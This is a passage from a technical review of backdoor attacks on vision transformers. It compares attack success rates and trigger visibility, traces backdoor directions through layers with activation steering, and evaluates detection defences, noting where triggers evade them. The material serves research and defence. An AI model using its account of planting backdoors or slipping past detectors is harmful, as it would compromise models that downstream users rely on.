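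Average accuracy can hide a loss that falls mainly on one class, so Gong and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the source class, whose images Megatron is meant to redirect to the target class. On CIFAR-10, source-class accuracy was 91.1% with Megatron and 84.5% with the Hidden Trigger attack, while overall accuracy was 96.4% with both. Some loss is expected, because a clean-label attack of this type teaches the model that some features of the source class belong to the target class. But the researchers don't give the source-class accuracy of an unattacked DeiT, and some classes are harder than others. On CIFAR-100, Megatron's source-class accuracy was 92.0%, higher than the overall accuracy of 87.3%.

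### The price of a fainter trigger

An attacker can also accept a lower ASR to make the trigger less visible. PASTA's objective includes two terms that keep the trigger faint and the attention map unchanged. Liu and colleagues varied the weights of these terms for ViT-Tiny on the ten-class subset of ImageNet. Increasing both weights reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 10.8%, about chance level for ten classes. Clean accuracy stayed between 89.0% and 93.4% across all settings.

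With Megatron, clean accuracy fell as well. Dividing its trigger into more parts makes the change harder to see, and Gong and colleagues compared 2 parts with 32:

| Dataset | ASR, 2 parts → 32 parts | Clean accuracy, 2 parts → 32 parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% → 93.9% | 97.3% → 96.0% |
| GTSRB | 98.3% → 85.5% | 96.0% → 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.0% → 92.0% | 88.9% → 85.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.0% → 82.2% | 88.4% → 87.2% |

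The ASR and clean accuracy fell together on all four datasets, which suggests that an attacker doesn't have to sacrifice clean accuracy for a higher ASR. Both may depend on how well the model can separate triggered pictures from clean ones. A faint trigger makes this harder, so the model misses more triggered pictures and also makes more mistakes on clean ones. Training noise could have caused any one of the small drops in clean accuracy, but it is less likely to have caused a drop on all four datasets.

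Gong and colleagues' experiments on CNNs fit this explanation. When they raised the poisoning rate for BadNets on a ResNet-50 from 5% to 30% on Imagenette, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 71.3%, but the ASR reached only 35.1%. Their own optimised trigger had an ASR of 97.6% at the 30% rate, with a clean accuracy of 91.5%.

### How many poisoned pictures an attack needs

The poisoning rate below which attacks on ViTs fail varies. BadViT still worked at 0.2%, but some BackdoorBench ViTs reached an ASR of only about 40% to 70% at 1%. At 2%, AGEB still had an ASR above 95% with ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, while Megatron's was below 90% on every dataset.

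Part of this variation arises because the same poisoning rate can mean very different numbers of pictures. PASTA's 2% is about 240 pictures on the ImageNet subset and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, while its 1% on full ImageNet is nearly 13,000. The ASR was at least 98.7% in all three cases. 240 pictures are enough for PASTA partly because the model sees each of them many times, whereas the white patch failed on DeiT-T with 13,000 pictures that the model saw only once. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the dataset and the length of training.

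Poisoning fewer images doesn't seem to preserve much clean accuracy. When Gong and colleagues raised Megatron's poisoning rate from 2% to 10%, clean accuracy changed from 93.2% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.8% to 93.3% on GTSRB, and it fell by less than a point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The attack success rate rose by 8 to 18 points over the same range. An attacker who can poison more images would therefore usually do so, and the main reasons to poison fewer are limited access to the training data and the risk that someone inspects it.

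## How the trigger's signal moves through the layers

Attack success rates and clean accuracy measure only a backdoored model's outputs. To study what happens inside the model, Karayalçin and colleagues looked for the trigger's representation in 33 backdoored ViTs. In each one, they found a single direction that could activate the backdoor, and in almost every case the backdoor needed that direction to work.

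### The residual stream

Because a ViT's layers add to the tokens instead of overwriting them, each token is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, writes the update for one token as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

where hₗ is the token after layer l. The vectors z_attn and z_mlp are intermediate results of self-attention and of the small neural network that processes each token separately (the MLP). The two W matrices convert them into the numbers that the layer adds to the token, 768 for each in ViT-Base.

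Transformers seem to represent many properties of their input as directions in this space. For example, the further a token lies along the direction for fur, the more strongly it represents fur. Earlier work on language models found one direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and Karayalçin and colleagues used the same method to look for a backdoor direction.

### One direction per layer

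The method needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the trigger. For N pairs, let xₗ be the model's activations in layer l for the clean picture and x′ₗ those for the same picture with the trigger. The backdoor direction is the average difference:

rₗ = (1/N) Σ (x′ₗ − xₗ)

Suppose that a token had only two numbers instead of 768, and that three pictures gave these values:

| Picture | Clean | With the trigger | Difference |
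|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Truck | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Frog | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| Average | | | (0, 3) |

The trigger changes the first number differently in each picture, and these changes cancel out. It always raises the second number by 3, so the average change is (0, 3). If the model predicts the target class whenever the second number exceeds 1.5, adding (0, 3) to a clean picture at (5, 0) should switch the backdoor on. Subtracting (0, 3) from the triggered truck gives (4, 1), which switches the backdoor off but doesn't quite restore the clean truck's (3, 1).

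Karayalçin and colleagues computed the direction in two ways, from the class token alone and from all 197 tokens joined into one vector. The second version contains a separate change for each image patch.

### Adding and removing the direction

The researchers used activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it processes an input. Working in one layer at a time, they added the direction to the activations for clean pictures and subtracted it from the activations for triggered ones. The table uses the layer where the combined effect of the two rose most from the previous layer.

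They also removed the direction from the weights. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

In the toy example, r is (0, 1), and the formula sets the second row of every such matrix to zero, so no layer can change the second number in response to the picture. Here r is presumably the class-token version, because the all-token vector has too many entries for these matrices.

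| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| ASR with the real trigger | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean pictures sent to the target class, class token steered | 59.3% | 62.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% |
| Clean pictures sent to the target class, all tokens steered | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Triggered pictures classified correctly, class token steered | 22.8% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
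| Triggered pictures classified correctly, all tokens steered | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| ASR after removal from the weights | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Triggered pictures classified correctly after removal | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| Clean accuracy, before → after removal | 95.4% → 93.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 82.8% → 82.0% |

Adding the direction to all tokens activated the backdoor almost as well as the trigger did, and removing the direction from the weights nearly eliminated the backdoor. The averages cover only backdoors that the models had learned well, because they apparently exclude 15 of the 48 models, whose attack success rates were below the 90% cut-off.

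Subtracting the trigger's signal in a single layer was less successful. This leaves the weights unchanged, so when the researchers corrected only the class token, later layers could copy the signal back into it from the patch tokens. Removing the signal from the weights affects every token in every layer, but it still didn't restore full accuracy on triggered pictures. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the trigger distorting the picture.

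The one clear exception was the blended attack on CIFAR-100, where removal lowered the ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9% at a 5% poisoning rate. A blended image such as Hello Kitty looks different in every patch, so the model may use several directions to recognise it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because removal worked for the blended attack on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy falls only slightly overall, but much more for one class. The paper's appendix gives precision and recall without naming the class, but it is almost certainly the target class. The recall figures are consistent with a single class, since they are whole percentages on CIFAR-100, which has 100 test pictures per class, and multiples of 2% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 50. On CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 5%, the model's recall of genuine target-class pictures fell from 75% to 14% for WaNet, and from 90% to 0% for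 TrojanNN, a patch trigger.

Losing one class out of 100 lowers overall accuracy by at most one point. A model that never predicts the target class also necessarily has an ASR of zero. The removed direction therefore seems to contain ordinary evidence for the target class as well as the trigger's signal. Removing it also raised the TrojanNN model's accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.3% to 55.7%, so the removal did more than delete a class.

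Steering in late layers has a similar problem. The model has already detected the trigger by then, so the average difference between triggered and clean pictures may mostly represent the target class rather than the trigger. A vector computed from genuine pictures of that class might work just as well. The paper doesn't test such a vector or a random one of the same length.

### When the signal reaches the class token

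Steering one layer at a time shows where the direction takes effect. For fixed triggers such as BadNets, TrojanNN and the blended image, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers. Steering only the class token had almost no effect in those layers, but its ASR rose sharply over two or three layers late in the network. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the model first represents the parts of a fixed trigger separately in the patch tokens and later combines them in the class token.

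A ViT's patch embedding is linear, which helps explain the early success of the all-token version. Adding the average difference right after the embedding has the same effect as adding the average pixel change to the picture, which for a fixed trigger is close to pasting the trigger on. WaNet, BPP (the colour-reducing BppAttack) and InputAware, which generates a different pattern for each picture, change the pixels differently each time. Their changes partly cancel in the average, and all-token steering didn't reach the normal ASR until later layers for these attacks.

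WaNet, BPP and SSBA reached the class token in earlier layers than the fixed triggers did. SSBA's curve rose sharply in layer 6 of 12 on CIFAR-10 and in layer 5 on the other two datasets. Each attack's curves had similar shapes across datasets and poisoning rates, so the type of trigger seems to matter more than the images or the poisoning rate.

The researchers suggest that a ViT can detect a subtle, widespread change in each token separately, while a fixed trigger needs different detectors in different positions. This explanation fits the blended image better than it fits BadNets, whose small square may need only one or two detectors. Dilution could be another reason, though nobody has tested it. If attention is spread evenly, a signal present in every patch reaches the class token at full strength, but a signal in a single patch is almost lost. A small trigger would then barely affect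 the class token until it reached a layer whose attention singles it out.

To see whether the pattern holds beyond the standard ViT, Karayalçin and colleagues also steered their Tiny ImageNet versions of DeiT-S and Swin-S, using the average of Swin's tokens in place of a class token. With BadNets, all-token steering worked from the earliest layers and class-token steering only in the last few. With WaNet, all-token steering began to work a few layers in and class-token steering around the middle. The order was the same as in the standard ViT, although they tested only two attacks on one dataset.

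### Switching the direction on with adversarial noise

The researchers also looked for the backdoor direction without using the trigger. They changed each pixel of a clean picture by at most 8 steps out of 255, solely to make the model misclassify it. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the backdoor direction, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

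On CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 5%, the noise made the BPP model assign about 31% of pictures to the target class, compared with 2% for the WaNet model and 0.2% for the blended model. In the WaNet model, the similarity in layer 6 averaged 0.68 for pictures assigned to the target class and −0.12 for the rest. With BadNets, it was close to zero for both groups. Faint noise can apparently resemble a faint trigger closely enough to activate its direction, but it can't resemble a visible square like the BadNets trigger.

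Noise added to triggered pictures had to undo the backdoor, so the similarity was negative. In the BadNets model, for pictures that returned to their original class, the similarity was 0.00 in layer 5 and −0.64 in layer 9, which fits the late arrival of fixed triggers. With InputAware, it was still −0.08 in layer 10, then −0.78 in layer 11. InputAware's trigger changes from picture to picture, yet its signal seems to arrive even later than BadNets's, so a varying trigger doesn't always reach the class token early.

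### The same method in convolutional networks

CNNs have backdoor directions too. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, computed the same average difference from 100 pairs of pictures in two PreActResNets, a variant of ResNet. They subtracted it from triggered pictures at five depths, from just after the first convolution (0) to the last block (4). The table shows the accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures in the 18-layer network:

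| Attack | Clean accuracy | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blended | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| InputAware | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

This resembles the all-token results in ViTs. The direction for a fixed trigger works from the start, WaNet's works only after some processing, and InputAware's works only at the end. As in ViTs, the best depth for an attack was similar across datasets and networks. This part of the pattern therefore can't be due to self-attention. It probably depends on how consistently the trigger changes the pixels and how much processing the network needs to turn those changes into a common signal.

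The corrected CNNs came closer to their clean accuracy than the steered ViTs did, but this doesn't show that CNNs are easier to repair, because the two studies chose layers differently. Ahlers and colleagues could pick the best of five depths for each attack, while Karayalçin and colleagues used the layer with the largest jump, which isn't necessarily the one that restores the most accuracy.

Two other studies of ResNet-18 also find that the signal has a simple structure. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean images along the backdoor direction of a BadNets model, and the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) traces the signal through individual neurons and finds that the neurons involved in the backdoor connect strongly to similar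 neurons in the previous layer, which amplifies the trigger's effect.

The class-token result has no equivalent in CNN experiments, because a CNN has no class token. The closest counterpart is the average over positions before the final layer, which exists only at the end of the network.

### A test that needs only the weights

Some triggers' signals arrive early, which suggested a way to find backdoors without any images. A ViT's final layer has a weight vector cᵢ for each class i, and the class scores high when the class token points in the same direction as cᵢ. Since the residual stream runs from the first layer to the last, an early layer can write directly in that direction. In a backdoored model, this could be a shortcut from the trigger to the target class.

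Karayalçin and colleagues therefore calculate |cᵢᵀW| for the matrices W that write to the residual stream in the first few layers. Each entry above a threshold t raises the score sᵢ of that class. They then compare the two highest scores:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t)

Here "other" means all classes except the top one. If the top class scores 30, the second scores 6 and the standard deviation is 2, Z is 12. The test flags a model when Z is above 3, in which case the top class is the suspected target.

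The test easily detected WaNet and BPP and identified the correct target class across many combinations of threshold and number of layers. Results for SSBA were often borderline, and patch triggers such as TrojanNN left no clear sign. This fits the layer-by-layer results, since a fixed trigger's signal reaches the class token too late to need a shortcut in the early layers.

The test takes about a minute per model and needs no data, but the researchers don't report how often it flags an unattacked ViT. A defender would also have to choose the threshold and the number of layers in advance, because trying many combinations until one gives a high Z would make false alarms more likely. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could evade the test fairly easily.

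Older tests of this kind exist for CNNs. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) uses the weights to estimate how strongly each channel can react to a change in its input, and prunes the suspicious channels. Such methods don't carry over directly to ViTs, where a feature can be spread over many of a token's 768 numbers instead of having its own channel.

### Directions compared with attention maps

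Yuan and colleagues attribute the success of patch triggers to self-attention, which connects the class token to every patch from the first layer. But the steering results suggest that ordinary patch triggers have little effect through the class token until much later layers. Earlier layers could still contain a trace of the trigger that is too weak or in the wrong form to change the prediction.

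A direction can also reveal triggers that an attention map misses. WaNet barely disturbed the attention map in the AIBA experiments, but it had a clear direction in Karayalçin and colleagues' models, and removing that direction from the weights eliminated the backdoor. The direction also reflects the effect of the value vectors and the MLPs, which an attention map leaves out. The MLPs may matter a great deal, since *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) traces the backdoor in small language models mainly to the MLPs and finds that the attention heads can stay as they were in the unattacked model.

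Attention maps have the advantage of showing which patches and heads are involved. According to *DetectViT*, a conspicuous patch trigger attracts nearly all heads, unlike a faint, widespread one. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) found that the trigger in a larger ViT with a BadNets backdoor changed what individual heads represent, with the largest changes in the deeper layers. That agrees with the late arrival of fixed triggers, but a backdoor direction alone can't show which heads carried the signal. Researchers could find out by blocking the class token's attention to the trigger's patch in one layer at a time and measuring the ASR.

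### Finding the direction without the trigger

The method's main limit is that making the pairs of pictures requires knowing the trigger. A defender usually doesn't know it, so Karayalçin and colleagues present the method as a research tool, not a defence. *ProjLens* (2026), which studies the small network that connects an image model to a language model, has a comparable limit. It finds that subtracting one main component of the weight change often weakens a backdoor considerably, but a defender needs the clean weights to compute that change.

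Ahlers and colleagues avoided the problem in CNNs by starting from pictures that another detector had flagged. They subtracted the average activations of 100 clean pictures from those of the flagged ones. They combined this with a second estimate, the difference between each flagged picture and a blurred and recoloured copy, assuming that these changes damage the trigger more than the object.

On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network's accuracy on triggered pictures reached 86.2% for BadNets and 64.0% for the blended attack by the tenth flagged picture. With the trigger known and the best depth chosen, accuracy was 91.7% and 93.0%, so the estimate from flagged pictures was nearly as good for BadNets but much worse for the blended attack. Ahlers and colleagues tested only CNNs, so it is unknown whether ten flagged pictures would be enough to find a ViT's backdoor direction.

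## Detecting and removing backdoors with attention and patch changes

If a trigger attracts a large share of a ViT's attention, the attention map should show where it is. A defender can then cover that part of the picture without knowing what the trigger looks like. Other defences remove or rearrange parts of the picture without using an attention map, then check whether the prediction changes as it would for a picture without a trigger.

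### Covering the brightest region

Subramanya and colleagues' defence maps the regions that most influenced the prediction and smooths the map so that a single bright point doesn't determine the result. It then covers the brightest region with a block the size of the trigger and classifies the picture again. It does this for every picture because the defender doesn't know which ones contain a trigger. Subramanya and colleagues tested the defence on models they had attacked with the Hidden Trigger method, using a 30-by-30-pixel trigger.

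| Model | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% → 31.0% | 81.7% → 74.2% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.3% → 76.0% |
| VGG16 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.7% → 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |

The defence cut the ASR by more than half in ViT-Base, CaiT and PatchConv, which all use attention, but made little difference in the CNNs. ResNet-50's increase of 2.4 points is 12 of the 500 test pictures and could easily be chance. In the published examples, the ViT's map highlighted the trigger, and the model predicted the correct class again once the block covered the trigger. ResNet-50's map was usually brightest away from the trigger.

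The defender has to guess the size of the trigger, but the guess can be rough. Subramanya and colleagues tried blocks from 10 to 70 pixels wide. A 30-pixel block worked best, but every size lowered the attack success rate, and accuracy on clean images varied little.

### Is it the map or the network?

The researchers used different maps for the CNNs and the transformers. For the CNNs, they used Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a convolutional layer by how strongly the predicted class's score depends on them. On the last layer of ResNet-50, this gives a map of 7 by 7 cells. For the transformers, they used the gradient version of attention rollout, which gives 14 by 14 cells in ViT-Base. Grad-CAM may therefore have placed the block less precisely. The researchers didn't try both maps on the same model, so the table can't show whether the map or the network made the difference.

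The defence worked about as well on PatchConv, a convolutional network that uses attention only in its final step, as on ViT-Base. Convolutional features can therefore keep enough information about the trigger's location for the defence to work. The defence may need only a final attention step, or the kind of map that such a step makes possible.

Maps have also found triggers in some backdoored CNNs, so the failure on ResNet-50 doesn't apply to CNNs in general. Subramanya and colleagues cite Februus, an earlier defence that removes the suspicious region and fills in the gap, and note that such methods work on CNNs attacked with BadNets. The Hidden Trigger attack is a harder test because its trigger never appears in the training data.

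Grad-CAM found important regions in clean pictures. A block over the region it highlighted covers only 1.8% of the picture, but it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 10.4 points and ViT-Base's by 2.1. ViTs' better tolerance of missing regions may explain part of this gap, although CaiT, also a ViT, lost 7.5 points.

An occlusion map would allow a fairer comparison. The defender slides a grey square across the picture and records how much the predicted class's score falls at each position. The method works the same way for any architecture, including ResMLP, which the researchers left out because they knew of no reliable map for it. If an occlusion map found the trigger in ResNet-50, Grad-CAM would be the likely cause of the failure.

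### Training with missing regions

Covering a region can hide part of the object when there is no trigger. To make ViT-Base less dependent on any single region, Subramanya and colleagues also covered the most influential 30 by 30 pixels of each picture during training. In another version, they dropped the tokens for that region altogether. Accuracy in this table is for clean pictures from the source classes only:

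| Training method | ASR, before → after defence | Accuracy, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pictures | 61.4% → 16.4% | 77.4% → 73.2% |
| Region covered | 59.0% → 12.6% | 79.8% → 76.4% |
| Tokens dropped | 42.0% → 8.0% | 88.3% → 82.7% |

Dropping tokens gave the lowest attack success rate, even before the defence covered any part of the image at test time. The researchers think dropping tokens forces the model to use larger parts of the image, so a small trigger has less influence.

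However, an 11-point gain in accuracy is surprisingly large, and the models may not have been tested on the same pictures. With 500 pictures, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but the unrounded accuracies with dropped tokens, 88.33% and 82.67%, aren't. They would fit 300 pictures, or six of the ten pairs of classes. If those six pairs were easier to classify or harder to attack, part of the improvement didn't come from dropping tokens.

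Covering one region of an image helps much less when the trigger is spread across the whole image, as in WaNet. The map-guided block lowered WaNet's ASR on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%. A randomly placed block lowered it to 39.6%, so the map contributed only 3.6 points, or 18 of 500 images. In contrast, the early-layer weight test described in the previous section detects WaNet easily but misses patch triggers.

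### PatchDrop and PatchShuffle

Doan and colleagues developed two tests that need no map. Both divide the picture into a grid of square blocks, which don't have to match the ViT's own patches. PatchDrop removes a random selection of the blocks, and PatchShuffle puts all the blocks in a random order. Each test repeats its change T times and counts how often the predicted label differs from the original one:

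F(x) = Σₜ 1[f(x) ≠ f(Rₜ(x))]

f(x) is the model's label for picture x, Rₜ(x) is the picture after the tth random change, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree.

PatchDrop checks for labels that change unusually often. Suppose a trigger lies inside one block of an 8 by 8 grid and the test drops 6 of the 64 blocks in each trial. The trigger disappears in about 9% of trials, so in 50 trials the label should change about five times. A clean picture of a truck may keep its label in every trial, because the rest of the truck remains visible.

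PatchShuffle shuffles blocks of an image and checks whether the predicted label changes unusually rarely. Shuffling a clean picture of a truck destroys the truck's shape, so the model usually predicts a different label. If the trigger is a faint reflection across the whole picture, every block still contains part of it after shuffling, and the model may continue to predict the target class.

To set the thresholds, the defender runs both tests on fewer than 1,000 clean pictures. The PatchDrop threshold is the 90th percentile of the PatchDrop counts, and the PatchShuffle threshold is the 10th percentile of the PatchShuffle counts. The defence flags a new picture if its PatchDrop count is above the first threshold or its PatchShuffle count is below the second, so the defender doesn't need to know the type of trigger.

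The table compares the original ViT with BiT, a large ResNet with the same pre-training. The ReFool attack uses a reflection as its trigger. The detection rate is the share of triggered pictures that the defence flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean pictures it flags.

| Attack | Dataset | ViT, detected | ViT, false alarms | BiT, detected | BiT, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
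| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 12.3% |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 94.9% | 1.2% | 93.9% | 7.1% |
| BadNets | Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 98.6% | 57.4% |
| ReFool | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 16.8% | 79.1% | 33.1% |
| ReFool | GTSRB | 84.1% | 4.4% | 83.3% | 7.9% |
| ReFool | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 12.3% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

With BadNets, the defence detected about as many triggered pictures in BiT as in the ViT. The ViT had a lower false alarm rate because its predictions for clean pictures changed less often when blocks were missing. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, its clean accuracy fell only slightly even when nearly half of the picture was missing. With ReFool on Tiny ImageNet, the models differed in detection instead, and the defence missed almost every triggered picture in BiT.

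Doan and colleagues say that the defence falsely flags less than 3% of clean pictures on ViTs in the BadNets test. That is true of the ViT on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on Tiny ImageNet the rate was about 35%. This is higher than expected, because each threshold should flag at most about a tenth of clean pictures, and the two together no more than a fifth. The clean pictures used for calibration may have differed from the test pictures, or the researchers may have set the thresholds differently.

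STRIP, an older defence, uses a similar idea: it blends a picture with many clean ones and checks whether the prediction remains unusually certain. When Subramanya and colleagues tried STRIP on ImageNet with 100 clean pictures for each test picture, the difference between clean and triggered pictures was too small to be useful in several architectures, including ResNet. PatchDrop's weak results on Tiny ImageNet may have a similar cause, because when many classes are similar, a small change to a clean picture can easily change its predicted label.

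### BadViT against three defences

Yuan and colleagues tested PatchDrop against BadViT on ImageNet, with 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures. They report a true positive rate (TPR), which is the detection rate, and a true negative rate (TNR), which normally means the share of clean pictures that a test correctly leaves alone:

| Share of blocks dropped | TPR / TNR, 10 trials | TPR / TNR, 100 trials |
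|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.9% / 70.7% | 99.6% / 99.6% |
| 2% | 49.1% / 47.9% | 89.6% / 88.6% |
| 5% | 23.0% / 25.9% | 35.9% / 38.1% |
| 10% | 12.8% / 15.0% | 15.0% / 17.4% |

Under the normal definition of the TNR, two rates of 99.6% would mean that PatchDrop was almost perfect. But Yuan and colleagues conclude that it failed, because they interpret the TNR as the share of clean pictures that the test wrongly flags. The confusion may come from Doan and colleagues, who use the normal definition in their text but call the TNR a "clean-sample mis-detection rate" in one figure caption.

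The numbers fit Yuan and colleagues' interpretation better. In all 12 combinations they tested, the TPR and TNR are within 5 percentage points of each other, even though both range from about 12% to 99.6%. A test that can't distinguish clean from triggered pictures would produce this pattern, because it flags the same share of each. Under the normal definition, the test would have had to err about equally often on clean and triggered pictures in every combination, which is unlikely. It would also have done much worse than guessing when it dropped 10% of the blocks.

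PatchDrop therefore probably failed, but BadViT may not be the cause. If the threshold is the 90th percentile for clean pictures, the false alarm rate should stay near or below 10% at any drop rate. A rate of 99.6% suggests that the threshold was set differently or that the test contained an error. The difficulty of ImageNet could also have contributed. Running PatchDrop on the same model with a white square as the trigger would show whether BadViT's pattern matters, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

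PatchDrop could struggle at low drop rates because it would rarely remove the trigger. If the test drops 1% of the blocks and the trigger lies in one of them, it removes the trigger in about one of every 100 trials. An uncertain model such as DeiT-T, which misclassifies more than a quarter of clean ImageNet pictures, may change its label at least that often on a picture without a trigger.

Neural Cleanse examines the model instead of individual pictures. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class. A backdoor should make the pattern for the target class unusually small. An anomaly index measures how much smaller the smallest pattern is than the others, and an index above 2 usually counts as suspicious.

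With a basic trigger, the index was 2.74 for DeiT-T and 4.63 for ResNet-18, and the method identified the correct target in both. With BadViT, the index was 2.56, but the method identified the wrong class. The mask size adds up how strongly a pattern replaces each pixel, so completely replacing one input patch gives 256. The wrong class's pattern had a mask size of 11.1, compared with 332.0 for the real target's.

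Yuan and colleagues count this as detecting the backdoor but missing its target. It could equally be a false alarm, since the suspicious pattern had no obvious connection to the attack. An unattacked DeiT-T might also have one class that a very small pattern can make it predict, and Yuan and colleagues give no index for such a model. To save time, they also searched only the first 40 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and searching all of them could have given a different result.

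Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean pictures and then fine-tunes the model. Pruning the fully connected layers of DeiT-T left BadViT's attack success rate above 85% until 90% of the neurons were gone, by which point clean accuracy had fallen sharply. Fine-tuning afterwards didn't remove the backdoor either. The backdoor may use many of the same neurons as ordinary classification, or it may depend on the attention layers, which this pruning left intact.

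### Removing poisoned pictures from the training data

A defender who trains the model can look for triggers before anyone uses it. Doan and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for 50 epochs, used it to flag suspicious training images, then removed them and trained again. They had no clean images for calibration in this experiment, so they used fixed thresholds.

After this procedure, the ASR of BadNets on the ViT was 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on both GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, about the level of a clean model. The ASR on BiT was almost as low, but its clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on GTSRB and 8.7 on Tiny ImageNet compared with the poisoned models, while the ViT lost at most 0.9 points. The defence had probably removed many clean training images along with the poisoned ones.

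*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay for Finetuning Vision Transformers* (2024) avoids the second round of training. It trains a small ViT to make confident predictions on poisoned pictures and uncertain ones on clean pictures. The small ViT then filters the pictures while the main ViT trains. The main ViT learns normally from the pictures that pass. For the suspicious ones, it takes training steps in the opposite direction, which weaken the link between each picture and its label.

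This method can work on triggers that barely change the attention map, because it relies on how easily a small model learns them. But a trigger that the small model learns slowly might pass the filter. BadNets may be an example, since the ResNet that Wu and colleagues tracked learned the BadNets pictures relatively slowly.

### Masking a picture step by step

Many users download an encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of features, and build their own classifier on top of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this situation in *BackdoorIDS*. It needs only the encoder and the picture, with no clean data or training.

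The test divides the picture into 16 by 16 blocks and masks them one after another in random order, and the encoder computes the picture's features at every step. In a clean picture, the features should change gradually. In a picture with a trigger, they should hardly change while the trigger still works, then jump when the mask has covered enough of it. The test stops after masking three quarters of the picture, because even a clean picture's features change abruptly when almost nothing is left.

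To decide what counts as a jump, the test measures the average distance between the features of the first five versions of the picture. It multiplies this distance by a fixed factor and uses the result as the radius for a clustering algorithm. The test accepts the picture if all the versions belong to one cluster and flags it as triggered if there are several.

Huang and colleagues compared their test with the patch-processing defence by Doan and colleagues. Two of the encoders came from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and another came from LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can read pictures. Each cell gives the detection rate first and the false alarm rate second:

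| Encoder | Attack | BackdoorIDS | Patch processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadEncoder | 95.8% / 17.4% | 84.3% / 22.7% |
| ResNet-34 | Drupe | 82.8% / 19.2% | 74.7% / 25.1% |
| ResNet-50 in CLIP | BadCLIP | 93.1% / 28.4% | 63.1% / 31.8% |
| ViT-B/32 in CLIP | BadCLIP | 95.8% / 25.8% | 83.0% / 26.8% |
| ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | BadVision | 97.0% / 23.8% | 41.0% / 27.5% |

The two BadCLIP rows allow the closest comparison of architectures. Patch processing's detection rate for triggered pictures was 20 points higher with the ViT than with the ResNet, but BackdoorIDS did almost equally well with both. Huang and colleagues explain the jump as the trigger taking over the model's attention and then releasing it. But the test also worked on a ResNet-18, which has no self-attention, so it seems to need only a trigger that dominates the final features.

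The false alarms are a serious problem. In the BadCLIP test with the ViT, 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures had a trigger. At the published rates, the test would flag about 2,400 of these and 12,200 clean pictures, or about five clean pictures for every triggered one. If every flagged clean picture counts as a mistake, clean accuracy falls from 61.4% to 46.9%, although the ASR falls from nearly 100% to 4.1%. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 blocks reduced the false alarm rate to 6.7% but also lowered the detection rate to 86.4%. Many users would probably prefer the coarser grid.

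Small triggers could also escape detection. If a trigger lies almost entirely in one of the 256 blocks, the test has a one-in-four chance of stopping before it masks that block, in which case no jump occurs. The experiments used larger triggers. BadEncoder's covered about a tenth of the picture, and BadCLIP's was 32 pixels wide. Huang and colleagues cite BadViT but don't test its one-patch trigger.

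The test could no longer detect triggers in the ViT version when the CLIP images were compressed to a JPEG quality below 40.

### Defences designed for CNNs

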